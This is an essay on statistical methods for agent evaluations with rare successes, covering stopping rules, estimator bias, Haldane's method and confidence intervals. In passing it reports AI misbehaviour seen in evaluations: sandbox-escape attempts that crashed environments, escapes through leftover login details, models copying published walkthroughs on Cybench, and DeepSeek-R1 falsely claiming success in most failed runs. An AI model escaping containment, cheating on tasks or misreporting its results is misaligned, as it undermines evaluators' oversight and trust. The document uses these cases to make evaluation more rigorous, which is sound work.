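*EverydayBench* (2026), a test of everyday digital work, excludes attempts interrupted by a timeout or an execution failure and repeats them until one run finishes cleanly. This is reasonable if the network caused the timeout, but if the agent was slow or stuck, the timeout was a failure. Excluding such failures can greatly raise some agents' measured success rates. On the hard tasks in *ScienceIDE* (2026), a collection of scientific coding tasks, a Qwen model used up its budget in 37.3% of attempts, while Anthropic's Haiku had no recorded timeouts. If both models succeeded in 1% of all attempts, discarding the timeouts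 would raise Qwen's rate to 1.6% and leave Haiku's at 1%.

Crashes are harder to classify because an agent can break its own test environment. When Marchand and colleagues gave newer models longer runs on SandboxEscapeBench, the sandbox had become unresponsive in all 14 of Claude Mythos Preview's failures and in 20 of Claude Opus 4.6's 31. The models had caused these crashes by trying risky attacks. The researchers counted them as failures because a crash during a real attack would attract attention and end the attack. Discarding the crashes as infrastructure faults would have removed all of Mythos Preview's failures.

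The plan should therefore define invalid runs by their cause, and whoever applies the definition shouldn't know whether the run succeeded. Shen and colleagues gave each restart a fixed identifier that included its random seed. If a process was killed or the grading couldn't finish, they repeated the run under the same identifier and reported the number of repeats. To enlarge a sample, they added the next seeds in order. This prevents an evaluator from quietly rerunning a trial to replace a disappointing result.

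Stopping at the first success also inflates the estimated success rate if trials run in parallel and only finished runs are counted. Successful runs tend to be shorter because the agent stops when it reaches the goal. In Irregular's network challenge, a successful run cost $7.15, compared with $40.18 for the average run. If an evaluator starts 20 trials at once and cancels the rest when one succeeds, the cancelled runs are mostly slow ones that would have failed.

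A simple solution is to run the trials in batches, finish every batch and count all its trials. With batches of 20, a test that stops after the first batch with a success takes 95 trials on average when p is 1%, compared with 87 for the first-success design, but it gives the evaluator an answer much sooner.

### Keeping the cap and the set-up fixed

An evaluator who chooses the cap after seeing results can make equally capable agents look different. Suppose two agents each have a 1% success rate, and the evaluator stops testing one after 20 failures but gives the other up to 200 trials. The first has an 18% chance of a recorded success and the second has an 87% chance. If only the second succeeds, a reader who sees just "solved" and "not solved" would conclude that it is better. Evaluators can cause this without intending to mislead, because people naturally try harder with a model they expect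 to succeed.

If the plan has to change, for example because the first 20 trials cost far more than expected, the evaluator should write down the change before running the next stage. *Alignment Backfire* (2026), a study of groups of language-model agents in 16 languages, planned 480 runs for its first stage and 720 for its second. The researchers registered their hypotheses after analysing the first stage and before starting the second, so readers can tell which predictions the earlier data could have influenced. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* reports the changes its researchers made after seeing pilot data as deviations from the original plan.

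The agent must stay the same too. Improving the prompt or adding a tool after 20 failures can be worthwhile, but it creates a new agent. The 20 failures belong to the old agent, so the new one should start at trial 1 with its own cap. Otherwise, one success in the extension might be reported as one in 200 when the improved agent had a much higher success rate.

If an evaluator raises the token limit per trial between stages and then sees a success, nobody can tell whether the higher limit or the extra trials produced it. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that about 8% of the institute's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. But on two sets of security challenges in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), the models gained little beyond 1 million tokens, and one that often reached its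 limit did no better with a higher one. The evaluator should set the limit in a small pilot and leave the pilot trials out of the count.

The task can become easier while the test is paused. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* tests models on real phones, databases and other systems whose flaws may become public at any time. Irregular therefore considers runs in June and September not comparable, even on the same version of the benchmark. For tasks like these, the extension should follow soon after the first 20 trials.

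Evaluators can rarely tell from the results alone that something changed. If an update raised the success rate from 1% to 5% after trial 20, the first 20 failures would look normal, since even an agent with a 5% success rate fails 20 times in a row 36% of the time. They have to rely on recorded model versions, settings and dates.

### Verifying a lone success

When an agent succeeds once in 200 trials, the whole finding depends on that run, and even a good automatic grader can pass a failed run by mistake. If the grader wrongly passes 0.5% of failed runs and the agent never succeeds, the chance of at least one false success rises from 10% over 20 trials to 63% over 200. To keep that chance below 5% over 200 trials, the grader could wrongly pass no more than about one failed run in 3,900.

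False successes matter even when the agent has some real ability. With a true success rate of 1% and the same grader, a fixed test of 200 trials gives an average of two real successes and one false one. If the test instead stops at the first recorded success, that success has a 33% chance of being false. The evaluator should therefore check a success before stopping and, if it is false, count the trial as a failure and continue the test.

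A grader can also correctly record a success that doesn't show the intended ability. In SandboxEscapeBench, an agent succeeds if it retrieves a secret text from outside its container, and the grader accepts only an exact match. But in two of the four unintended escapes mentioned earlier, models used default login details left in the surrounding virtual machine. Another relied on a weakness other than the one the task was designed to test. Marchand and colleagues closed these routes and kept reading transcripts of successful runs to look for new ones.

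An agent with internet access may look up the answer. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation reviewed transcripts from Cybench, a set of 40 public security challenges, and found three cases where GPT-5 used online solutions to solve a challenge and one where o3 did. Once, GPT-5 downloaded a published walkthrough and submitted the secret text it contained. Any one of these cases could be the only success in a test of 200, though all four would hardly affect an average over many runs.

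A test with one or two successes doesn't need automatic review, because a person can read every successful transcript in full. The reader should check that the agent reached the goal, that it used the ability the task is meant to test, and that nothing left over from an earlier trial helped it. The agent's own account isn't enough, since Marchand and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 claimed success in 87% of the failed runs they examined. For large numbers of transcripts, CAISI found it useful to start with automatic reviewers that flag too much, check the flagged cases by hand and then refine the reviewers' instructions.

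Replaying the recorded actions in a fresh environment is a better way to confirm a rare success than running the agent again. If the true success rate is 1%, the next 20 trials will probably all fail, so those failures are almost no evidence against the first success. Shen and colleagues replayed 94 recorded runs of their coding agent and reproduced 70 exactly. The others contained output that changed from one run to the next, so a mismatch alone doesn't prove that a success was false.

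If the successful run used a shortcut, the evaluator can leave the task unchanged, count the run as a failure and continue. Closing the shortcut changes the task, so the count should then restart from trial 1. In either case, the evaluator should report the shortcut as a separate finding, because finding an unplanned way around a security barrier is an ability in itself.

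## What stopping at the first success does to the estimate

An evaluator who stops at the first success, on trial N, observes a success rate of 1/N. On average, this rate is too high. If the true rate is 1% and the number of trials has no cap, the observed rate averages 4.65%.

### Where the bias comes from

The first success comes on trial n if n − 1 trials fail and the next one succeeds, which has probability p(1 − p)^(n − 1). To get the average of 1/N, multiply each possible rate 1/n by its probability and add up the results for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Taking out a factor of p/(1 − p) leaves the sum of (1 − p)^n / n, which is the standard series for ln(1/p). The average observed rate is therefore

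p × ln(1/p) / (1 − p)

For p = 1%, the average estimate is 0.01 × 4.605 / 0.99, or 4.65%. For p = 0.1%, it is 0.69%. As success gets rarer, the bias shrinks in percentage points but grows relative to the true rate. The average estimate is 2.6 times the true rate when p is 10%, 4.7 times at 1% and 6.9 times at 0.1%.

The number of trials up to the first success, N, averages exactly 1/p, or 100 for a 1% task, but the observed rate, 1/N, is too high on average. Suppose one test succeeds on trial 10 and another on trial 190. Their trial counts average 100, but their observed rates are 10% and 0.5%, which average 5.3%. This average is too high because the early success raises the observed rate 9 points above the true rate, while a late success can never lower it by more than 1 point.

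An early success inflates the estimate much less when the number of trials is fixed at 200. After a success on trial 10, the evaluator runs another 190 trials, most of which fail and bring the estimated rate back down. If the evaluator stops at the first success, those trials are never run and the estimate stays too high.

Capping each test at 200 trials lowers the average estimate only slightly, to 4.60%, because the cap replaces only estimates below 0.5% with zero. About 3.4 of the 4.6 percentage points come from tests that succeed within the first 20 trials, including one point from the 1% of tests that succeed on the first trial and give an estimate of 100%. A typical test is less misleading than the average suggests, since half of all tests run past trial 69 and give estimates of about 1.4% or less.

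The same reasoning gives the direction of the bias for other stopping rules. Each trial that takes place succeeds with probability p, whatever happened before it, so the expected number of successes is p times the expected number of trials. It follows that

bias of k/n = −Cov(k/n, n) / E[n]

where E[n] is the expected number of trials and Cov is the covariance, which is negative if high observed rates tend to come from short tests. Stopping on a success produces exactly that pattern, so the bias is upward. Robertson, Choodari-Oskooei and colleagues (2022), in *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II*, a guide for medical researchers, likewise trace the bias to a correlation between the estimate and features that depend on the results, such as the number of patients.

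Simon's two-stage design has the opposite bias because it stops early after too many failures. *What inference for two-stage phase II trials?* explains that a trial with very few early responses ends before the low figure can be corrected. In the nine-patient example from Simon's tables, the observed rate averages 3.0% if the true response rate is 5%.

Stopping early doesn't always cause a large bias. A researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute tested the interval-width rules in *Knowing When to Stop* by running all the planned trials in nine settings and comparing the full scores with the scores at the point where the rules would have ended the test. The average difference was 0.0003 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the lowest score was about 5%. At rates closer to zero, stopping after a run of failures would make the reported rate too low, so the rules treat the interval as five times wider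 when the estimated rate is below 1%.

### The average observed rate under each design

In the full extension, the evaluator reports k/20 if any of the first 20 trials succeeds, and k/200 otherwise. The first 20 trials contribute p to the average, just as they would in a fixed test of 20, because the tests that continue have no successes at that point. With probability (1 − p)^20, the evaluator runs another 180 trials, which produce 180p successes on average and so an average observed rate of 180p/200, or 0.9p. Adding the two parts gives

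p + 0.9p(1 − p)^20 = p(1 + 0.9(1 − p)^20)

For p = 1%, this is 0.01 × (1 + 0.9 × 0.818), or 1.74%. In the stopped extension, the first 20 trials contribute the same amount, but if the first success comes on a later trial n, the estimate is 1/n. The average estimate is p plus the sum of p(1 − p)^(n − 1)/n from n = 21 to 200, or 2.16% for p = 1%.

| True success rate | Fixed design | Full extension | Stopped extension | First-success design |
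|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.10% | 0.19% | 0.31% | 0.57% |
| 1% | 1.00% | 1.74% | 2.16% | 4.60% |
| 5% | 5.00% | 6.61% | 6.06% | 15.77% |
| 30% | 30.00% | 30.02% | 30.00% | 51.60% |

Completing the first 20 trials removes almost all the bias for tasks the agent solves often. When successes are rare, a large bias remains even if the extension is also run in full, because any task that stops after the first stage has at least one success in 20, so its observed rate is at least 5%.

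If an agent's true success rate on a task is 1%, 18% of tests stop after the first 20 runs, and their estimates average 5.5%. The other 82% continue to 200 runs, and their estimates average 0.9%. On a benchmark of 100 such tasks, about 18 would have an estimated success rate at least five times the true rate, although all 100 are equally hard.

Robertson and colleagues describe the same split in medical trials, where results tend to be too high in trials that stop early for benefit and too low in those that continue. They report disagreement over whether the bias is large enough to matter in medicine. It is clearly large enough to matter when an agent succeeds at a task 1% of the time and the first stage has 20 trials.

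They also note that stopping earlier generally makes the bias larger. With a first stage of m trials and a cap of 200, the average observed rate is p(1 + (1 − m/200)(1 − p)^m). For a task with a 1% success rate, a first stage of 78 trials requires the fewest trials on average, and the average observed rate falls to 1.28%.

### Other figures from the same runs

Stopping on a success also biases other measures that are correlated with success. Robertson and colleagues quote a warning about this from the US Food and Drug Administration. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task in 1% of runs and gets at least halfway in 5%, including all the successful runs. The first-success design would give an average halfway rate of 8.5%, because most tests end with a success.

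Stopping at the first success also biases the usual estimate of pass@k. The estimate is unbiased when the number of attempts per problem is set in advance, as in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025). *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks, also sets the number, running 20 trials on each of 507 tasks. If a test stops at its first success, on trial N, the formula reduces to k/N when N is at least k. For a task with a 1% success rate, the true pass@20 is 18%, but the estimate from such tests averages 41%, counting tests that succeed within 20 trials as 100%.

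Putting the observed rate into 1 − (1 − p)^k does not solve the problem, because this estimate of pass@k is biased even with a fixed number of trials. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* shows this bias in simulations. With 200 trials at a true rate of 1%, the estimate of pass@100 averages 55%, but the true value is 63%.

### Haldane's method

The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane found a way to stop on successes without biasing the estimate. Haldane (1945), in *On a method of estimating frequencies*, proposed counting until a chosen number of successes, r, and then estimating the rate as

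(r − 1) / (N − 1)

where N is the number of trials it took. Statisticians call this inverse binomial sampling, because the number of successes is fixed and the number of trials varies.

The last trial is always a success because the test ends there, so its outcome gives no information about how common successes are. Haldane's formula leaves it out and divides the r − 1 earlier successes by the N − 1 earlier trials.

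To check that the formula is unbiased, note that the r-th success comes on trial n with probability

C(n − 1, r − 1) × p^r × (1 − p)^(n − r)

Multiplying C(n − 1, r − 1) by (r − 1)/(n − 1) gives C(n − 2, r − 2), so each term in the average is p times the probability that success number r − 1 comes on trial n − 1. Those probabilities add up to 1, so the average is exactly p for any r of at least 2.

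The simpler estimate r/N is still biased upward. With a true rate p of 1%, it averages 1.5% if the evaluator stops at r = 3 successes and about 1.25% at r = 5. *Estimating odds and log odds with guaranteed accuracy* (Mendo, 2024) gives a bound on the average of 1/N, which implies that r/N averages less than rp/(r − 1 + p).

Haldane's method also keeps the relative error nearly the same across small success rates because, unlike a fixed design, it runs longer when successes are rarer. Lengyel's *Note on the Unbiased Estimation of a Function of the Parameter* gives the standard error as about p√((1 − p)/(r − 2)) for r of at least 3, so the relative error is close to 1/√(r − 2) when p is small. Mendo and Hernando (2010) add in *Estimation of a probability with optimum guaranteed confidence in inverse binomial sampling* that the relative error is at most this value, whatever the true rate.

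| Successes before stopping | Relative error for rare successes | Average trials if p = 1% | Average trials if p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 300 | 60 |
| 5 | 58% | 500 | 100 |
| 6 | 50% | 600 | 120 |
| 11 | 33% | 1,100 | 220 |
| 102 | 10% | 10,200 | 2,040 |

With r = 2 the estimate is unbiased but very unstable, with a relative error of 191% at a true rate of 1%.

The National Academies' *Data and Management Strategies for Recreational Fisheries with Annual Catch Limits* (2021) applies the method to rare fish. If officials wait until 20 fish of a rare species have been caught, and the total catch by then is 10,000 fish, they estimate the species' share as 19/9,999, or 0.19%. The report's table slightly understates the error for small counts. For three successes it gives 87%, but the correct figure for a very rare species is 100%.

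High precision takes many trials under any stopping rule. Mendo and Hernando calculate that an evaluator using inverse sampling needs 17 successes for a 90% chance that the estimate is within a factor of 1.5 of the true rate, whatever that rate is. No estimate based on inverse sampling can guarantee this with fewer successes. At a true rate of 1%, reaching 17 successes takes 1,700 trials on average.

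### Why one success is not enough

With r = 1, Haldane's formula gives 0/(N − 1), which is undefined if the success came on the first trial and zero if it came later. *Sequential estimation in the group testing problem* (Haber, Malinovsky and Albert, 2016) reports the same problem with pooled tests, in which a laboratory checks several samples at once. If testing stops at the first positive pool, the paper's corrected estimate of a trait's prevalence is always zero.

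An unbiased estimate does exist for r = 1, but it is useless. Let f(n) be the estimate the evaluator reports when the first success comes on trial n. To be unbiased, it must satisfy

f(1)p + f(2)p(1 − p) + f(3)p(1 − p)² + … = p

for every possible p. Dividing by p leaves a sum of powers of 1 − p that must always equal 1. That is possible only if f(1) is 1 and every other f(n) is 0. As Lengyel notes, the only unbiased estimate is therefore 100% if the first trial succeeds and 0% otherwise. For a 1% task, the evaluator would report 100% in one test out of a hundred and 0% in the rest. The average is exactly right, but no single report is close to the truth.

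### The only unbiased estimate after an extension

The full extension has the same difficulty, which is easiest to see in a test with at most two trials. The evaluator stops if the first trial succeeds and runs a second if it fails. Let a be the estimate after an immediate success, b the estimate after a failure and then a success, and c the estimate after two failures. An unbiased estimate needs

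a × p + b × p(1 − p) + c × (1 − p)² = p

for every p. Setting p to 0 shows that c must be 0. Dividing the rest by p gives a + b(1 − p) = 1, which holds for every p only if b is 0 and a is 1. So the evaluator must report 0% after a failure and a success, even though the agent has just completed the task. The natural estimate in that case is 50%, but it would be biased.

Girshick, Mosteller and Savage found a general formula for an unbiased estimate of the success rate in 1946. If a test ended with k successes in n trials, the estimate is the share of orders beginning with a success, among all the orders of successes and failures that could have led to that result under the stopping rule. Other statisticians later extended the formula to trials with more than two outcomes. For such trials, *Boundary crossing Random Walks, clinical trials and multinomial sequential estimation* (Bibbona and Rubba,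 2011) gives a condition under which no other bounded estimate is unbiased.

In a fixed design, the share of possible orders that begin with a success is k/n, the observed rate. In Haldane's design, the last trial has to be a success, so the share is (r − 1)/(N − 1). Under the 20-to-200 rule, every extended test begins with 20 failures, so no possible order begins with a success. The estimate is therefore 0 whether the next 180 trials produce one success or fifty.

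For the full extension, no other unbiased estimate can be built from k and n. Each possible result has a different number of failures, because a test that stops after 20 trials has between 0 and 19 and an extended one has between 20 and 200. If two unbiased estimates differed for some results, their difference would have to average zero at every true success rate p. But among the results where they differ, the one with the fewest failures is far more likely than all the others combined when p is close enough to 1, so the other differences can't cancel it out. The same argument applies to the stopped extension.

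*Identifying combined design and analysis procedures in two-stage trials* (Bowden and Wason, 2012) describes this estimate as the average success rate in the first stage, given the final result. Under the 20-to-200 rule, an extended test always has a first-stage rate of 0, so an evaluator who wants an unbiased estimate must in effect throw away the results of the 180 extra trials.

### Is an unbiased estimate worth having?

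These results suggest that unbiasedness is a poor goal for this kind of test. An estimate is unbiased if its average over many repetitions of the procedure is right, which can be true even if every individual estimate is absurd. An evaluator who sees three successes in an extended test of 200 trials has learned that the agent can do the task, and reporting 0% would hide that.

The unbiased estimate isn't more accurate either. For a task with a 1% success rate, its root-mean-square error, which combines bias and scatter, is 2.2 percentage points, the same as for a fixed test of 20 trials. The biased observed rate from the full extension has an error of 2.1 points. In simulations of a different sequential test, Bibbona and Rubba found that the unbiased estimate's average squared error was smaller for some true values and larger for others.

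The only unbiased estimate can also be unreasonable in other statistical problems. *The population frequencies of species* (1953) discusses estimating how many species a sample has missed. Leo Goodman had proved that, under certain conditions, this problem has only one unbiased estimate, but he warned that it could be unreasonable and suggested alternatives.

Bias also gives the same weight to errors of equal size in either direction. *Estimation of a probability in inverse binomial sampling* (Mendo, 2010) compares estimates of 1.9% and 0.1% when the true rate is 1%. Both are off by 0.9 points, but the first is nearly twice the true rate and the second is a tenth of it. In a test for a dangerous ability, the underestimate is usually worse, and an estimate of 0% is worse still.

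Robertson and colleagues recommend using unbiased or less biased estimates when they are available, and choosing the method in advance. This is good advice for agent tests too, but the available corrections work badly under the 20-to-200 rule. One method, which *What inference for two-stage phase II trials?* attributes to Guo and Liu, calculates the bias as if the observed rate were true and subtracts it. After one success in 20 trials, this lowers the estimate from 5% to 3.4%, which is reasonable. After two successes in an extended test of 200, it lowers the estimate from 1% to 0.26%, even though extended tests already tend to report too low a rate.

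Another option is to correct only the tests that reach the extension. Their first 20 trials are always failures, so the evaluator leaves them out and reports k/180. This is unbiased for extended tests, but it raises the average estimate over all tests of a 1% task from 1.74% to 1.82%. No formula can make up for a first stage that stopped at one success in 20, so the evaluator has to run more trials or choose a different stopping rule.

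### Remedies and their costs

The improvement to the first-success design that needs the fewest extra trials is to complete the stage in which the success occurs. For a task with a true success rate of 1%, running batches of 20 and always finishing the batch lowers the average observed rate from 4.60% to 2.03% and takes only eight more trials on average. In the stopped extension, finishing all 180 extra trials lowers the average from 2.16% to 1.74%, but takes 79 more trials on average.

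The remaining bias in the full extension comes from tests that stop after the first 20 trials. The evaluator can reduce it by extending the test after zero or one successes in those 20. For a task with a 1% success rate, this makes the average observed rate 1.14% and raises the average number of trials from 167 to 197. Tests of easy tasks still stop early, since an agent with a 30% success rate has less than a 1% chance of getting zero or one successes in the first 20 trials.

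Continuing to three or five successes removes the bias if the evaluator uses Haldane's formula. The test also needs a cap, because it would never end if the agent couldn't do the task. By the path-counting rule above, the estimate stays unbiased if the evaluator reports (r − 1)/(N − 1) when the r-th success arrives within 200 trials and k/200 when it doesn't. If the agent's true success rate is 1%, the chance of reaching three successes by trial 200 is 32%, and the chance of reaching five is 5%, so most of these tests run to the cap and the method saves few trials. Stopping at three successes is also imprecise on easy tasks. At a true rate of 30%, it takes ten trials on average, but the error is 19 percentage points, compared with 10 for a fixed test of 20 trials.

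After stopping at the first success, the evaluator can run a fresh batch of fixed size and estimate the success rate from that batch alone. This estimate is unbiased for the same reason that, as Bowden and Wason note, the second-stage rate is unbiased for two-stage trials that reach the second stage. The batch size can depend on how long the first success took, as long as the evaluator sets it before the batch begins.

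The fresh batch has to be large, since an agent that succeeds 1% of the time still has a 13% chance of no successes in 200 trials. A batch with no successes doesn't invalidate the verified success from the search, so the evaluator should report both results. They should calculate the rate from the fresh batch alone, because including the search trials would bring back part of the bias.

The table compares these procedures, with each search or sequential test capped at 200 trials. All use the observed rate k/n except those that stop at the third or fifth success, which use Haldane's formula with the cap.

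| Procedure | Average trials if p = 1% | Average trials if p = 30% | Average estimate if p = 1% | Root-mean-square error if p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-success design | 87 | 3 | 4.60% | 12.3 points |
| Stopped extension | 88 | 20 | 2.16% | 2.3 points |
| First success, then finish the batch of 20 | 95 | 20 | 2.03% | 2.2 points |
| Full extension | 167 | 20 | 1.74% | 2.1 points |
| Stop at the third success | 178 | 10 | 1.00% | 1.0 points |
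| Extend after zero or one success in 20 | 197 | 21 | 1.14% | 1.4 points |
| Stop at the fifth success | 198 | 17 | 1.00% | 0.7 points |
| Fixed design | 200 | 200 | 1.00% | 0.7 points |
| First success, then a fresh batch of 200 | 260 | 203 | 1.00% if the batch runs | 0.7 points if the batch runs |

For a single task with a success rate near 1%, the fixed design is a strong choice because it takes only 33 more trials on average than the full extension and cuts the error by two-thirds. The sequential procedures are more useful when the evaluator has many tasks and doesn't know which are easy, because they avoid running 200 trials on a task that the agent solves a third of the time. A fresh batch needs the most trials for a 1% task, but it is the only one of these remedies that can correct the estimate after a test has already stopped at its first success.

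## Putting an interval on the rate

Since a single success leaves the true rate very uncertain, an evaluator should report an interval as well as a rate. With so few successes, different methods can give very different intervals. Some methods that work well after a fixed number of trials are unreliable when the evaluator stops at the first success.

### Why the textbook interval fails

The usual textbook interval treats the observed rate as if it followed a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. With k successes in n trials and p̂ = k/n, it is

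p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

Statisticians call this the Wald interval. After 20 failures in 20 trials, p̂ is 0, so the interval runs from 0 to 0, even though 20 failures don't prove that the agent can never succeed. After one success in 200 trials, it runs from −0.5% to 1.5%, which includes impossible negative rates and leaves out plausible rates above 1.5%.

An interval's coverage is the share of repetitions in which it contains the true rate. For a task with a true rate of 1%, a 95% Wald interval excludes the true rate whenever no trial succeeds. Its coverage is therefore only 18% with 20 trials and 86.5% with 200.

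More trials don't reliably fix this. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated that, for a true rate of 0.5%, coverage rises to 94.5% at 591 trials and then drops to 79.2% at 592. It drops because the interval after a single success, which has a 15% chance of occurring, extends just past 0.5% with 591 trials but ends just below it with 592. Textbooks often advise using the interval only if np is at least 5 or 10, but an evaluator can't check that without knowing p.

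Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found the same problem in small evaluations of language models. They simulated 80,000 test results with 3 to 100 questions each. Even with 100 questions, 95% Wald intervals covered the true score only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed results, also did badly. It can't help after 20 failures, because every resample is also 20 failures.

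### Better intervals for small counts

The lower limit of the Clopper–Pearson interval is the rate at which k or more successes would have a probability of 2.5%, and the upper limit is the rate at which k or fewer would. For one success in 100 trials, the limits solve

1 − (1 − p)^100 = 0.025 and (1 − p)^100 + 100p(1 − p)^99 = 0.025

which gives 0.025% and 5.4%. If there are no successes, the lower limit is 0.

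When the number of trials is fixed in advance, this interval usually covers the true rate more often than the nominal 95%, because the number of successes must be a whole number. With 200 trials and a true rate of 1%, coverage is 98.4%. Brown and colleagues call the interval "wastefully conservative" for this reason.

The Wilson interval keeps the normal approximation but calculates the standard error from each candidate rate p instead of from the observed rate. It contains every p for which

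|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

After no successes, it runs from 0 to 3.84/(n + 3.84), so it never shrinks to zero width.

A Bayesian interval starts with a prior, usually a beta distribution, which covers rates from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, a and b. After k successes in n trials, the posterior, which combines the prior with the data, is a beta distribution with parameters a + k and b + n − k. The interval is the middle 95% of the posterior. A uniform prior has a = b = 1 and treats all rates as equally plausible. Jeffreys's binomial prior has a = b = ½ and puts more weight near 0 and 1. With Jeffreys's prior, Brown and colleagues set the lower limit to 0 if there are no successes.

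| Result | Wald | Clopper–Pearson | Wilson | Uniform prior | Jeffreys's prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0–0% | 0–16.8% | 0–16.1% | 0.12–16.1% | 0–11.7% |
| 0 of 200 | 0–0% | 0–1.8% | 0–1.9% | 0.01–1.8% | 0–1.2% |
| 1 of 100 | −1.0–3.0% | 0.025–5.4% | 0.18–5.4% | 0.24–5.4% | 0.11–4.6% |
| 1 of 200 | −0.5–1.5% | 0.013–2.8% | 0.09–2.8% | 0.12–2.7% | 0.05–2.3% |

The Clopper–Pearson, Wilson and uniform-prior intervals have similar upper limits, but their lower limits after one success are very different. For one success in 200 trials, the Wilson lower limit is seven times the Clopper–Pearson lower limit, and the uniform-prior lower limit is more than nine times the Clopper–Pearson lower limit.

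The higher limits are risky when successes are rare. Brown and colleagues show that the Wilson interval's coverage falls to about 84% at a true rate of 0.1765/n, or 0.088% for 200 trials. At that rate, the agent has a 16% chance of succeeding at least once, and even one success puts the whole interval above the true rate.

Despite this weakness, both papers recommend the Wilson interval for small samples. Brown and colleagues suggest it or Jeffreys's prior for up to 40 trials. For larger numbers, they prefer the simpler Agresti–Coull interval, which adds about two successes and two failures and then uses the Wald formula. But for one success in 200 trials, that interval runs from −0.2% to 3.1%, so it doesn't suit rare successes. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or a uniform prior, but their main simulation drew true rates evenly between 0 and 100%, so only about one in a hundred was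 below 1%. They also simulated models that usually do badly, and found that Bayesian intervals generally covered the true rate at least as often as Wald intervals. Wald intervals do poorly at a 1% success rate, so this is weak evidence that Bayesian intervals do well there.

The Clopper–Pearson interval is the safer choice when successes are rare. Its upper limit is barely higher, and its lower limit remains reliable with only one success. It is an even better choice when the evaluator stops early.

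### Coverage under each design

All the formulas above treat n as fixed in advance. In the first-success design, n is random, and an exact interval has to use the probabilities of that design. Suppose the first success comes on trial 100. The lower limit is the rate at which a success by trial 100 would have a probability of 2.5%:

1 − (1 − p)^100 = 0.025, so p = 0.025%

The upper limit is the rate at which the first 99 trials would all fail with a probability of 2.5%:

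(1 − p)^99 = 0.025, so p = 3.7%

The exact interval is therefore 0.025–3.7%, compared with 0.025–5.4% for one success in a fixed test of 100.

An evaluator who ignores the stopping rule and uses the Clopper–Pearson interval still gets at least 95% coverage. If the first success comes on trial n, the Clopper–Pearson and exact intervals have the same lower limit. The Clopper–Pearson upper limit is higher because it solves (1 − p)^(n − 1) × (1 + (n − 1)p) = 0.025, where the second factor is more than 1 and doesn't appear in the exact method's equation. If all 200 trials fail, both methods give the same interval. The Clopper–Pearson interval therefore always contains the exact one, so its coverage is at least as high.

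The same argument works if the evaluator stops at a chosen number of successes, as in Haldane's method. Mendo and Hernando offer a narrower interval for that design when the chosen number is three or more. Its upper limit is a fixed multiple of its lower limit, and the multiple is 3.54 for ten successes and 95% confidence. If the tenth success comes on trial 1,000, their interval is 0.50–1.76%, while the Clopper–Pearson interval is 0.48–1.83%.

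The table shows how often each nominal 95% interval contains a true rate of 1%.

| Interval | Fixed design | Full extension | Stopped extension | First-success design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 86.5% | 86.6% | 86.6% | 85.6% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 98.4% | 97.5% | 98.3% | 98.0% |
| Wilson | 94.8% | 95.4% | 98.3% | 84.3% |
| Uniform prior | 94.8% | 78.9% | 79.4% | 79.4% |
| Jeffreys's prior | 98.4% | 97.5% | 98.3% | 90.4% |

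The Wilson interval does well in the fixed design but not in the first-success design. If the first success comes within 17 trials, which happens 16% of the time, the lower Wilson limit is above the true rate of 1%. With a uniform prior, the interval is too high whenever the first success comes within 23 trials, which happens 21% of the time. The uniform prior also does badly in the full extension, because its lower limit after one success in 20 is above 1%.

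Clopper–Pearson's one weakness in the full extension is that its lower limit can exceed the true rate too often. For a two-sided 95% interval, this should happen in at most 2.5% of repetitions, but at a true rate of 0.12% it happens in 4.3%. The lower limit is too high if the agent succeeds at least once in the first 20 trials, which has a 2.4% probability. If those trials all fail, it is also too high after two or more successes in the next 180, which adds another 2.0%. Each stage alone stays below 2.5%, but together they give the evaluator two chances to overestimate the rate. The interval still covers the true rate 95.7% of the time, because its upper limit is never too low at this rate.

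The problem matters if an evaluator wants to claim that the success rate is at least some minimum. A simple correction is to use a 97.5% interval at each of the two possible stopping points, which keeps the total error on each side at 2.5% or less. This widens the interval only slightly. After 200 failures, the upper limit rises from 1.8% to 2.2%. *Exact Methods for Multistage Estimation of a Binomial Proportion* (2013) extends this approach to more stages, with a Clopper–Pearson interval at each stage and an adjustable error rate.

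The stopped extension doesn't need the correction. Its tests end at the first success after trial 20, so no second success can raise the lower limit.

### Should the stopping rule matter?

Suppose one evaluator plans exactly 100 trials and the agent succeeds only on the last. Another plans to stop at the first success, which also comes on trial 100. Both have the same record of 99 failures followed by a success. If the success rate is p, the probability of that sequence is

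p(1 − p)^99

for both evaluators. As a function of p, this probability is called the likelihood. The likelihood principle states that if two results have the same likelihood, up to a constant factor, they provide the same evidence about p.

A Bayesian who uses the same prior for both tests follows this principle. With a uniform prior, the interval is 0.24–5.4% for both tests. A frequentist, who judges a method by its errors over many repetitions, gets 0.025–5.4% for the first test and 0.025–3.7% for the second.

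The difference can change a decision. Suppose a company will drop a safeguard only if a test rules out a success rate of 5%, with at most a 2.5% chance of error. In the fixed test, an agent with a 5% rate has a 3.7% chance of succeeding at most once in 100 trials, so the company must keep the safeguard. In the first-success test, the same agent has a 0.6% chance of failing the first 99 trials, so the company may drop it. The fixed test's probability is higher because it also includes results in which the only success comes before trial 100.

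Supporters of the likelihood principle find this absurd, because the evaluator's plan had no effect on the agent and the records are identical. To calculate a frequentist interval, a reader has to know what the evaluator would have done if trial 50 had succeeded. The evaluator may never have decided, or may have stopped at trial 100 because the money ran out. In 1962, the statistician Allan Birnbaum argued that the likelihood principle follows from two others that many statisticians accept. One is that an analysis needs only a summary containing all the information about p. The other is that if a coin toss decides which of two experiments to run, only the one that took place matters. Statisticians still dispute his proof.

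If true success rates follow the prior distribution, 95% Bayesian intervals contain the true rate 95% of the time, however the evaluator decides when to stop.

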